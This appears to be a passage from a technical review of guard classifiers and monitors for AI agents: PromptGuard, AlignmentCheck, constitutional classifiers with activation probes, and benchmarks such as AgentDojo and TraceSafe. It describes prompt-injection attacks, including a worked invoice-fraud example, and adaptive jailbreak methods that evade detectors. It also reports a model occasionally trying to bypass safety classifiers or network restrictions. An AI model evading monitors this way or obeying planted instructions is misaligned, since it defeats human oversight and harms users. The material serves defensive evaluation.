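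AlignmentCheck is itself a language model, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too. To reduce this risk, Chennabasappa and colleagues withhold tool results and give it only the agent's reasoning and actions. In the invoice example, this removes the most important evidence, which is the old account number from step 5 and the small print from step 3. AlignmentCheck would receive only the user's request to pay Harlow Print and the agent's steps towards paying Harlow Print £4,200. Chennabasappa and colleagues point out that agents often write down their motives, for instance "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such a statement would reveal this attack, but the small print also tells the agent not to mention the change.

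How well the check works depends on the model that runs it. Meta built a test of 600 scenarios on a simulated smartphone, half of them with planted instructions. Llama 4 Maverick detected over 83% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Smaller models raised more false alarms, and even their correct verdicts could rest on poor reasoning. In one scenario, the user wants to buy Halloween supplies, but a planted line makes the agent list saved apartments instead. A model with 1 billion parameters correctly flagged the action, but its explanation was about a failed search for product IDs.

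CodeShield uses fixed rules to search the code an agent writes for more than 50 kinds of known weakness. In Meta's example, an agent copies an insecure way of building a database query from a popular web post. The post contains no planted instruction, so PromptGuard 2 has nothing to detect. CodeShield rejects the code, and the agent revises it until it passes. A quick scan settles about 90% of cases and sends the rest to a slower analysis. On hand-labelled samples, 96% of CodeShield's flags were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure code.

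### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, introduced in section 1, became the usual test for systems like this. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that programmed tests inspect the simulated environment and the tool calls after the run to determine whether an attack worked. The result therefore doesn't depend on another language model's evaluation.

Chennabasappa and colleagues reported the attack success rate and utility below. The last column gives the loss of utility relative to the unguarded agents, calculated from the unrounded figures.

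| Guard | Attack success rate | Utility | Relative loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% | – |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 7.5% | 47.0% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% | 9.7% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% | 10.6% |

PromptGuard 2 prevented more than half of the successful attacks with almost no loss of completed tasks. Adding AlignmentCheck prevented most of the rest, but the agents then completed about 9% fewer tasks than with PromptGuard 2 alone. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the loss from using both checks modest. Whether it is modest depends on how often attacks occur. At the rates in the table, if 100 of every 10,000 runs contained an attack, adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard 2 would prevent about 6 more successful attacks but leave about 430 more ordinary tasks unfinished. A bank might accept that for payments, but few people would accept it for an assistant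 that sorts their calendar.

### How the replay affects these figures

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the scanners on stored runs from AgentDojo's public leaderboard rather than on a live agent. In these runs, ten models had each done the tasks once without attacks and once with them. The scanners checked each run message by message. If either scanner flagged something at any point, a harmless run that had succeeded was counted as a failure, and a run in which the attack had succeeded was counted as defended.

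The relative loss of utility is therefore a false positive rate for whole runs. AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged at least one step in 9.7% of the harmless runs that had succeeded. Its false positive rate on Meta's smartphone test was 2.5%. The difference may be partly because a long run gives the scanner many chances to make a mistake, and one mistake was enough to fail the run.

A live agent could sometimes recover from a false alarm, for example by finding the same information elsewhere after the framework removed a web page, so the real loss of utility could be smaller than in the table. The replay may also overstate how well the framework stops attacks, because a live agent that has accepted the attacker's goal may try another route after a block, and a stored run can't show this. The scoring rule also doesn't require the flag to come before the harmful action. In the invoice example, a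 flag on the final message at step 8 would count as a successful defence, although the money left at step 6.

All the attacked runs used the "important instructions" attack, in which the planted text is written as an important message to the model. This is close to the explicit wording PromptGuard 2 was trained to detect. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that the set covers a narrow class of attacks and that PromptGuard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied ones.

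The agents, which include GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also out of date, and newer models resist these attacks much better. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already had low attack success rates on AgentDojo without the paper's added defences. If an agent already ignores nearly all of these fixed attacks, a guard can prevent only a few more, but its false alarms still stop the agent from completing some tasks.

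### Tests by others in 2026

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on PromptGuard. It compares fifteen injection detectors on the tool results that agents read. The AgentDojo benchmark includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Liu ran these calls without an agent or an attack, which produced 339 harmless tool results from 97 tasks. Liu then planted attacks, reran the calls, and labelled every result that changed as injected.

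Liu did the same with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, planting attacks in product names. He also used BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Recall in the table is again at a 1% false positive rate, but the false alarms in the first two rows were measured at each classifier's default threshold.

| Measure | PromptGuard 1 | PromptGuard 2, 22M | PromptGuard 2, 86M |
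|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Recall, AgentDojo | 9.5% | 60.9% | 69.4% |
| Recall, τ-bench | 2.9% | 60.8% | 57.9% |
| Recall, BIPIA | 36.0% | 31.7% | 10.4% |

These results support Meta's account of the first version's false alarms, since PromptGuard 1 would have interrupted more than half of the AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present. They also support Meta's claim that version 2 reduces utility only slightly. Version 2 raised a false alarm on 2.1% of tasks, which is close to the 1.5% utility loss in Meta's replay. But its recall is well below the 97.5% and 88.7% that Meta measured on its private set. Attacks inside tool results seem to be harder to detect than jailbreak prompts.

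In the BIPIA row, Meta's older, broader classifier found more than three times as many planted instructions as the 86M model that replaced it. Narrowing the target made the newer model miss more of them, since many ask for something harmless, such as an unrelated task or an answer in a different format, and don't use the language of a jailbreak.

Liu found that a high score on one benchmark poorly predicts the score on another. PIGuard, a rival detector trained on data that included over a thousand BIPIA inputs, caught 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, again at a 1% false positive rate. At its default threshold, it also flagged a harmless tool result, "Password updated.", with the maximum score. Horizon-Labs' detector did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Its developers had trained it on documents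 and tool results with planted instructions.

Liu also gave two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request along with each tool result. They caught 57.4% and 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks, fewer than PromptGuard 2 did. This suggests that giving a model the user's request is not enough by itself, though it doesn't test AlignmentCheck, which reads the agent's actions and uses a much larger model.

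Liu's and Meta's attacks were all fixed in advance, and fixed attacks can be very easy to block. In *CT0*, a simple text-matching rule stopped all 64 attacks in a small AgentDojo test, but the agent finished the user's task in only 18 attacked runs, down from 42 without the rule. A real attacker would reword the instruction once the rule blocked it.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated that kind of attacker. The program starts with known attacks and records how often each one succeeds against a guarded agent. A language model reads the scores, suggests why some attacks failed, and writes a new version to try. It has no access to the internals of the agent or the guard. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and found that fixed attacks often made them look much safer than they were. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the adaptive attacks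 succeeded 28.0% of the time. Most of the defences either failed against the adaptive attacks or greatly reduced the agent's utility.

The adaptive attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine the action, for example by asking the agent to deal with an email, than when the user named the action. Such open-ended requests also give a check like AlignmentCheck little to compare the agent's actions with.

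## How do constitutional classifiers work, and what do their results say about agents?

Constitutional classifiers are guard classifiers that Anthropic trains on examples generated by language models from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic first built them to stop people from getting instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons from its Claude models. When Anthropic tested the January 2026 version, attackers spent about 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness.

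That test measured whether Claude gave detailed answers to eight questions, so it is good evidence about dangerous knowledge but weak evidence about an agent's actions. Anthropic has since trained similar classifiers against cyberattacks and tested them on tasks that an agent carries out. The early results are encouraging, but they cover only users who want to do harm, not agents that an attacker has misled.

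### From a written list to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the list of forbidden and permitted content a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted side includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted side essential for limiting false positives.

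A constitutional classifier learns the boundary between allowed and disallowed content mainly from its training data, whereas Llama Guard gets its categories from the prompt. To change the policy, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

A language model without refusal training generates the examples by writing requests for each category, then both harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The team then adds variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples and applying known jailbreak techniques to them, while an automated attacker writes new examples. The team also adds ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors, not from Claude's users.

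The first generation used two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and classifies it much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier reads only the reply. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply when the estimate passes a threshold. Late in training, the team scores the classifier on its highest estimate so far, because a live system can't undo a stop.

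### The first tests, in 2025

Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. One leaked answer is of limited use to a novice, who needs correct instructions for many steps and can't tell which ones are wrong.

The team invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers in place, and about 183 actively participated. Each tried to find one approach that would get answers to ten CBRN questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. A language model graded the answers against key points from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's.

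The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions at half the detail, although nine answered more than six. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, which means many high-scoring answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

One report did seem to answer everything, but this was due to a software fault that kept the system sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. An agent's harness would have a similar fault if it executed a tool call before receiving the classifier's verdict.

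The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for real use. A later version had smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

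In the 2025 paper, however, human attackers tested only the strict prototype. The paper therefore doesn't show that one system could both withstand skilled attackers and avoid blocking ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledges that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Further testing showed that attackers could sometimes get past the first generation because it judged prompts and replies separately, and some replies look harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply a few tokens at a time, together with the prompt. Llama Guard also reads both, but only once the reply is complete.

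The exchange classifier was the existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, reading the reply as well as the prompt. It needed no special training, but running it used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of input and output classifiers.

To reduce computation, the team built a cascade. A lightweight first classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second classifier, which determines whether the system refuses. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the team could set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

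In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Claude computes these states, called activations, anyway when it writes a reply, so the probe adds almost no cost. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

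$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean a higher probability. The second stage still uses the probe because it tends to make different mistakes from the other classifier. On a set of recorded attacks, the two together did better than either alone. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and fewer than 1% of those led to a refusal.

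### Training the activation probe

At each token $t$, the probe takes the activations $\psi_t$ from all layers of the guarded model and computes a weighted sum, $z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$. Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. A single odd token can produce a high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

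A window of about 16 tokens worked best. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it only has to store one number.

The labels create a harder problem because each training exchange has a single label $y$, which is 1 if the exchange contains harmful content and 0 if it doesn't, but the probe must produce a score at every token, before the reply is complete. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe's estimate towards 50% for both. Since a live system stops a reply at the first flag, a probe trained this way could cut off many harmless replies.

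The team therefore gives more weight to the errors at tokens where the probe's score is high:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that is small when the probability fits the label and large when it is confidently wrong. The weights $w_t$ come from a softmax over the scores, so they add up to 1. The setting $\tau$, which the team fixed at 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores.

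In an invented example with only three positions, suppose the smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 4.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a harmless opening | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, so the last score is a false alarm | 1.35 | 4.02 |

With equal weights, the probe is penalized more for the first exchange than for the second, even though its scores for the first are exactly right. Softmax weighting reverses this. It gives almost no weight to the two low scores at the first exchange's harmless opening, so they add almost nothing to the penalty. In the second exchange, which is harmless, the one high score gets nearly all the weight, so the penalty is large.

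Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to get CBRN information. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, so it performed nearly as well as the classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. Using fewer layers made the probe worse, as did leaving out the averaging or the weighting. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. The attacks were recorded, so none adapted to the probe.

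A probe also needs access to the model's activations. A developer who uses a model only through a company's API can't add one and has to rely on whatever the company runs.

### How the four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system in turn. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

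| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation pair | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The discovery rate fell by 73% from the first system to the last, but the last system's rate is based on a single discovery. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 discoveries on average. If discoveries occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none at that rate is about 12%. The final system is probably stronger than the first, but this test can't show whether it is stronger than the two in the middle.

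The four systems also didn't all guard the same Claude model, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with grading criteria. The higher reward and the samples should have helped the attackers, but the new questions could have been harder or easier than the old ones.

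Four attacks on the first-generation pair got answers to all eight questions, as did one attack on the exchange classifier. No participant in the reward programme did this against the last two systems, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. So although no participant got all eight answers from the final system in 1,736 hours, a better-equipped attacker might still succeed.

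The 0.05% refusal rate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, when the system ran in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic presents the result as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, their version of the first-generation system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new design.

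The system refuses about one query in 2,000, so few chat users would notice it. That rate is far below the false positive rates of the chat guards in section 2, but those guards cover a dozen or more kinds of harm and were tested on harder datasets, whereas most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with CBRN weapons.

### From dangerous answers to dangerous actions

The design should work for agents too. An exchange classifier can evaluate a tool call together with the user's request, and a probe can score the call's tokens.

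The accuracy figures are much harder to apply to agents. In every test above, attackers succeeded by getting a detailed written answer from Claude, and none had to make it carry out an action. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a chatbot with preset questions and that other uses remain an open question.

Instructions for making a CBRN weapon, such as a nerve agent, are dangerous whoever receives them, so a classifier can learn to recognise them from many examples. The payment in the invoice example contains no such text, and a classifier trained to detect forbidden subjects would not compare account numbers.

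The attacker in these tests was a user trying to misuse Claude, so a low rate of successful jailbreaks doesn't show how often the classifiers would catch a prompt injection or an overeager action.

### Cyber classifiers on tool-using sessions

Anthropic's newer classifiers against cyberattacks apply more directly to agents' work. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a two-stage system modelled on constitutional classifiers. A probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a trained language model, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges and attacks from automated red-teamers, giving extra weight to long agent tasks because these can enable widespread abuse. Separate real-time classifiers cover chemical and biological weapons.

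For Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that is also open to the public, Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
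| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow |

The second category shows why actions are harder to classify than weapons recipes. In a penetration test, a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. The commands may be the same as a criminal's, and any user can claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category by default and exempts users it has verified through a separate programme, so the classifier doesn't have to work out who is authorised.

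The cyber classifiers do not cover fraud or general financial crime, although Anthropic uses other classifiers to block some subjects outside their scope. Even a perfect cyber classifier would therefore not stop the invoice payment.

The Opus 5 tests do measure executed actions. In a closed environment, an attacking model tries to make Claude reach a goal such as encrypting a victim's files and contacting a control server. The attacker can make up to 400 calls to Claude, learns when the classifiers block it, and can return to an earlier point to try another approach. An automated check determines whether Claude reached the goal. Anthropic describes the attack success rate as very low and similar to Fable 5's. Because the attacker adapts and the check measures what happened, these tests are better evidence about agents than CBRN answers are.

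Outside testers found little more. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts specific to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none in 150 attempts per task. This testing was small compared with the 1,736 hours of the CBRN test, and all of it, including Anthropic's own, used an earlier snapshot of the model.

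None of these tests covers an agent that tries to get around the classifiers on its own initiative. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model occasionally tried to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions in order to finish a user's task. These attempts, together with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

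### False alarms and what happens after a block

Blocking borderline requests as a precaution makes the cyber classifiers harder to evade, but it also stops legitimate work. Anthropic calls this the safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For Opus 5, it then stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers need to fix their own software, and blocked defensive coding far less often. It widened the margin again for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

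Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 across Claude.ai, the coding agent Claude Code and Cowork, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks did not improve safety. The percentages are relative reductions from early testing, so they don't show how often a coding session still runs into a block.

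After a block, Anthropic also has an older model answer instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This should disrupt an agent partway through a long task less than a refusal would, although the older model may do the work less well.

The classifiers matter more when the model itself refuses less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards. Of the models compared, it helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. The released product also has the classifiers, which apply the same cyber policy as those of Opus 5 but with a temporarily wider margin.

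That protection is absent where Anthropic deliberately reduces the safeguards, as it does for cyber evaluators and some early-access partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. After incidents in outside test environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models in this way to follow a set of safety practices.

BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a slower check that Anthropic runs alongside its real-time classifiers. Claude assesses each conversation just after replying and records whether it may involve harm. The check doesn't block anything, and it isn't a guard classifier because the model is assessing its own conversations. On Fable 5, it found 78% of the conversations flagged by a classifier that costs more to run, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with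 a false positive rate of 1%. That classifier can be wrong too, so these percentages measure agreement between the two systems, not the share of all harmful conversations that Anthropic catches.

Other developers use similar cascades. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT agent, a tool-using product. OpenAI's first stage flags conversations that touch on sensitive subjects such as biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier then examines them. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts instead.

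## How accurate are chat safety classifiers when they read tool calls and trajectories?

Chat safety classifiers miss most unsafe agent behaviour in the tests described here. Llama Guard 3 caught fewer than one in five faults in one collection of tool-using runs, and Llama Guard 4 caught about 43% of harmful runs in another. Strong general-purpose models do much better on some collections, but smaller ones often flag most harmless runs as well.

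These tests use recorded runs, so a guard's verdict does not affect what the agent does. They show whether a guard can recognise a problem in a record it is given.

### Fitting a trajectory into a chat template

A chat guard's template has a place for a user's message and perhaps a reply, but no obvious place for a tool call or a tool result. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapted recorded agent runs to each guard's existing format when comparing guards.

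| Guard | How the run goes in | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | User's messages as the request, everything from the agent and its tools as the reply | A harmful reply |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | Same as WildGuard | "Unsafe" or "controversial" |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | The whole run as one user message | "Unsafe" or "controversial" |
| Llama Guard 4 | The whole run as one user message, with a label for each speaker | First line reads "unsafe" |
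| ShieldGemma | The labelled run in a yes-or-no prompt, with a rule about agent behaviour | "Yes" gets a probability of at least 50% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Request and reply, followed by a written rule about agent behaviour | A "yes" verdict |

In the invoice example from section 1, WildGuard would receive the instruction to pay Harlow Print as the request. The reply would contain all the evidence: the inbox search, the email with its small print, the supplier's old account number, the payment and the closing message. But WildGuard was trained on conversations in which the assistant wrote the whole reply, and here an attacker wrote part of it, so WildGuard might flag the small print even if the agent had ignored it and paid the right account.

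Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent this mistake by telling each guard that accepted a written rule to judge only what the agent did, attempted, recommended or helped with. WildGuard does not accept written rules. Llama Guard 4's input confuses the roles in a different way, because the agent's payment appears in a user message.

Long runs can exceed a guard's input limit. Granite Guardian had room for 6,500 tokens of agent and tool activity, and WildGuard had room for 29,000. When a run was too long, Jiang and colleagues kept the beginning and end and cut the middle. The invoice run is short enough to fit, but in a much longer version, the cut could remove both the email and the old account number, leaving a request to pay Harlow Print and a payment to Harlow Print.

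### Scores on recorded runs

Jiang and colleagues tested 19 existing systems and their own on 7,369 runs from six benchmarks. One benchmark, R-Judge, is an early test of whether models can recognise risk in records of agents at work. Its original release has 569 records covering programming, smart devices, software, the web and finance. In another, ATBench, a failure may emerge only after several actions that each look plausible. Its runs average about nine turns and 4,000 tokens.

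The results are F1 scores, which depend heavily on the share of unsafe runs in each benchmark. For comparison, a guard that flags every run would score 66.7 on ATBench, where half the runs are unsafe, and 72.2 on R-Judge, where 57% are. AgentHazard contains only unsafe runs, so recall can be calculated from the F1 score. The table includes the flag-everything scores and the calculated recall.

| Guard | F1, ATBench | F1, R-Judge | Recall, AgentHazard | Average F1, six benchmarks |
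|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 72.2 | 100% | 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 21.2 | 51.5 | 12% | 19.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 57.4 | 58.8 | 8% | 37.3 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1, 8B | 61.5 | 64.6 | 10% | 40.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 66.8 | 49.7 | 30% | 41.1 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 50.1 | 39.8 | 43% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B (general model) | 75.8 | 63.1 | 37% | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 96.8 | 87.4 | 77% | 83.1 |
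| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general model) | 95.5 | 86.3 | 88% | 84.2 |
| RePolicy, 4B | 99.4 | 82.2 | 98% | 88.2 |

None of the five chat guards clearly beat flagging everything on either ATBench or R-Judge. They may still be of some use, because F1 gives no credit for harmless runs that a guard correctly lets through, and a guard that rarely flags anything may also raise few false alarms. The AgentHazard results are clearer evidence of weakness. Each run pursues a harmful goal through steps that may look valid individually, and all five guards missed more than half of the runs. Llama Guard 4 caught 43%, compared with 69% of the harmful English replies in Meta's own chat test. The two sets contain different harms, so the change of format may explain only part of the gap.

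GPT-5.4's F1 of 96.8 on ATBench shows that the runs contain enough evidence for a capable model to tell safe from unsafe. Because the benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, that score means the model's miss rate and false positive rate are each at most about 7%. The general models received only the run and a short instruction to act as a safety auditor.

The six-benchmark average is less informative, because flagging everything would beat 16 of the 19 existing systems on it. OpenAgentSafety, whose runs come from agents working with real browsers, shells and messaging platforms, was the hardest of the six. Flagging everything would score 79.1 on that benchmark, while the best existing system scored 60.2 and RePolicy scored 62.8.

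RePolicy reads short descriptions of the available safety policies, picks up to five that apply to the run, and judges the run against their full text. Jiang and colleagues trained it on synthetic runs, first with examples and then with rewards for correct policy choices and verdicts. It has the highest average score, but its developers ran the comparison, and the general models didn't receive the policies that RePolicy could consult. Its scores of 99.4 on ATBench and 62.8 on OpenAgentSafety also suggest that a high score on one set of runs may not carry over to another.

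### TraceSafe: inserting a fault at a known step

A verdict on a whole run doesn't show whether the guard noticed the actual problem. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests guards on runs where the location of each problem is known. Five models carried out multi-step tasks from a public test of tool use, and the team kept only the runs that were entirely correct. A program then picked a step, checked that a particular fault could plausibly occur there, and inserted it. A language model sometimes wrote the inserted text, but ordinary code made the edit.

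The program then removed everything after the altered step, so each case ends with the proposed tool call or tool result that the guard should stop. The guard also receives the history up to that point. TraceSafe is therefore closer to a step-level check than the six benchmarks above.

The test has 1,080 cases, 90 in each of 12 fault categories, plus a set of unaltered runs. Chen and colleagues tested 13 general models and seven specialised guards. They first asked for a safe-or-unsafe verdict, with and without definitions of the categories. The table shows some of the results, and each category counts equally in the average recall.

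| Guard | Recall, no definitions | False positive rate, no definitions | Recall, with definitions | False positive rate, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 4% | 1% | – | – |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 7% | 1% | 30% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 14% | 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Google Cloud's guard | 91% | 80% | – | – |
| AWS Bedrock's guard | – | – | 48% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 53% | 35% | 70% | 43% |
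| GPT-5 mini (general) | 92% | 83% | 65% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 73% | 61% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3, 14B (general) | 88% | 86% | 92% | 90% |

The open chat guards called nearly everything safe, while most general models called nearly everything unsafe. A guard that flagged runs at random would have equal recall and false positive rates, so recall minus the false positive rate is a fairer measure than recall alone. With definitions, this difference was 27 points for gpt-oss-120b, 15 for GPT-5 mini, 14 for Llama Guard 3 and only 2 for Qwen3. These results don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that general models "consistently" outperform specialised guards. GPT-5 mini caught far more faults than Llama Guard 3 but flagged half of the harmless runs.

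Some models did much better when the question changed. When Chen and colleagues asked for one of five labels, "benign" or one of four groups of faults, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model classified 83% of the faulty runs and 84% of the harmless ones correctly. With the yes-or-no question and definitions, it had classified only 10% of the harmless runs correctly. The other three Qwen3 models also improved. No other general model reached a balanced accuracy of 60% with the five labels, and GPT-5 mini erred heavily in the opposite direction, classifying only about 10% of the faulty runs correctly. A prompt that works for one model may therefore be useless for another, so a developer has to measure both error rates again after changing the model or the prompt.

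### Which faults the guards caught

The next table shows the share of cases that three guards flagged in each category when they had the definitions.

| Fault | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3.3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in a tool's description | 4% | 20% | 61% |
| Instruction planted in a tool result | 4% | 85% | 93% |
| User's personal data sent to a tool that doesn't need it | 100% | 89% | 98% |
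| API key sent to a tool that doesn't need it | 82% | 37% | 100% |
| Internal system data sent to a tool that doesn't need it | 1% | 36% | 100% |
| Argument with missing units or format | 2% | 5% | 62% |
| Call to a tool that doesn't exist | 7% | 5% | 61% |
| Made-up argument value | 0% | 6% | 18% |
| Extra argument that nobody requested | 3% | 42% | 92% |
| Missing data type in a tool's definition | 9% | 9% | 58% |
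| Outdated version of a tool available | 4% | 10% | 28% |
| Tool description that contradicts its name | 0% | 12% | 69% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 4% | 14% | 43% |

Llama Guard 3 was excellent at finding leaked personal data and good at finding leaked keys, but it missed nearly everything else. gpt-oss-120b flagged 58% of the cases with a missing data type, only 15 points above its false positive rate on harmless runs (last row), so many of those flags may have had nothing to do with the fault.

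The category closest to the invoice attack is planted instructions in tool results. But one example from Chen and colleagues tells the agent to ignore its instructions and reset the administrator's password, which is much more explicit than small print about new bank details.

Some of the other faults are barely harmful. In one published example, the user asks for the last lines of a file, and the agent calls the right tool with only the file's name. The edit marks an optional setting for the number of lines as outdated and adds a replacement. The agent's call uses neither setting, yet the benchmark labels the run unsafe. GPT-5 mini classified it as safe, which counts as an error. In another example, the edit removes a file name from the user's request, so the name the agent uses counts as invented, though many users would be happy for the agent to choose one.

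Low scores in these categories therefore reflect both missed faults and reasonable disagreement about what counts as a fault. Chen and colleagues audited ten cases per category by hand with a security firm, but they don't guarantee that every unaltered run is safe in every setting. Scores in the categories for planted instructions and leaked data are better evidence about security.

### What the correlations can show

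Chen and colleagues also looked for an ability that predicts success on TraceSafe. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' TraceSafe scores and their scores on other benchmarks. The correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

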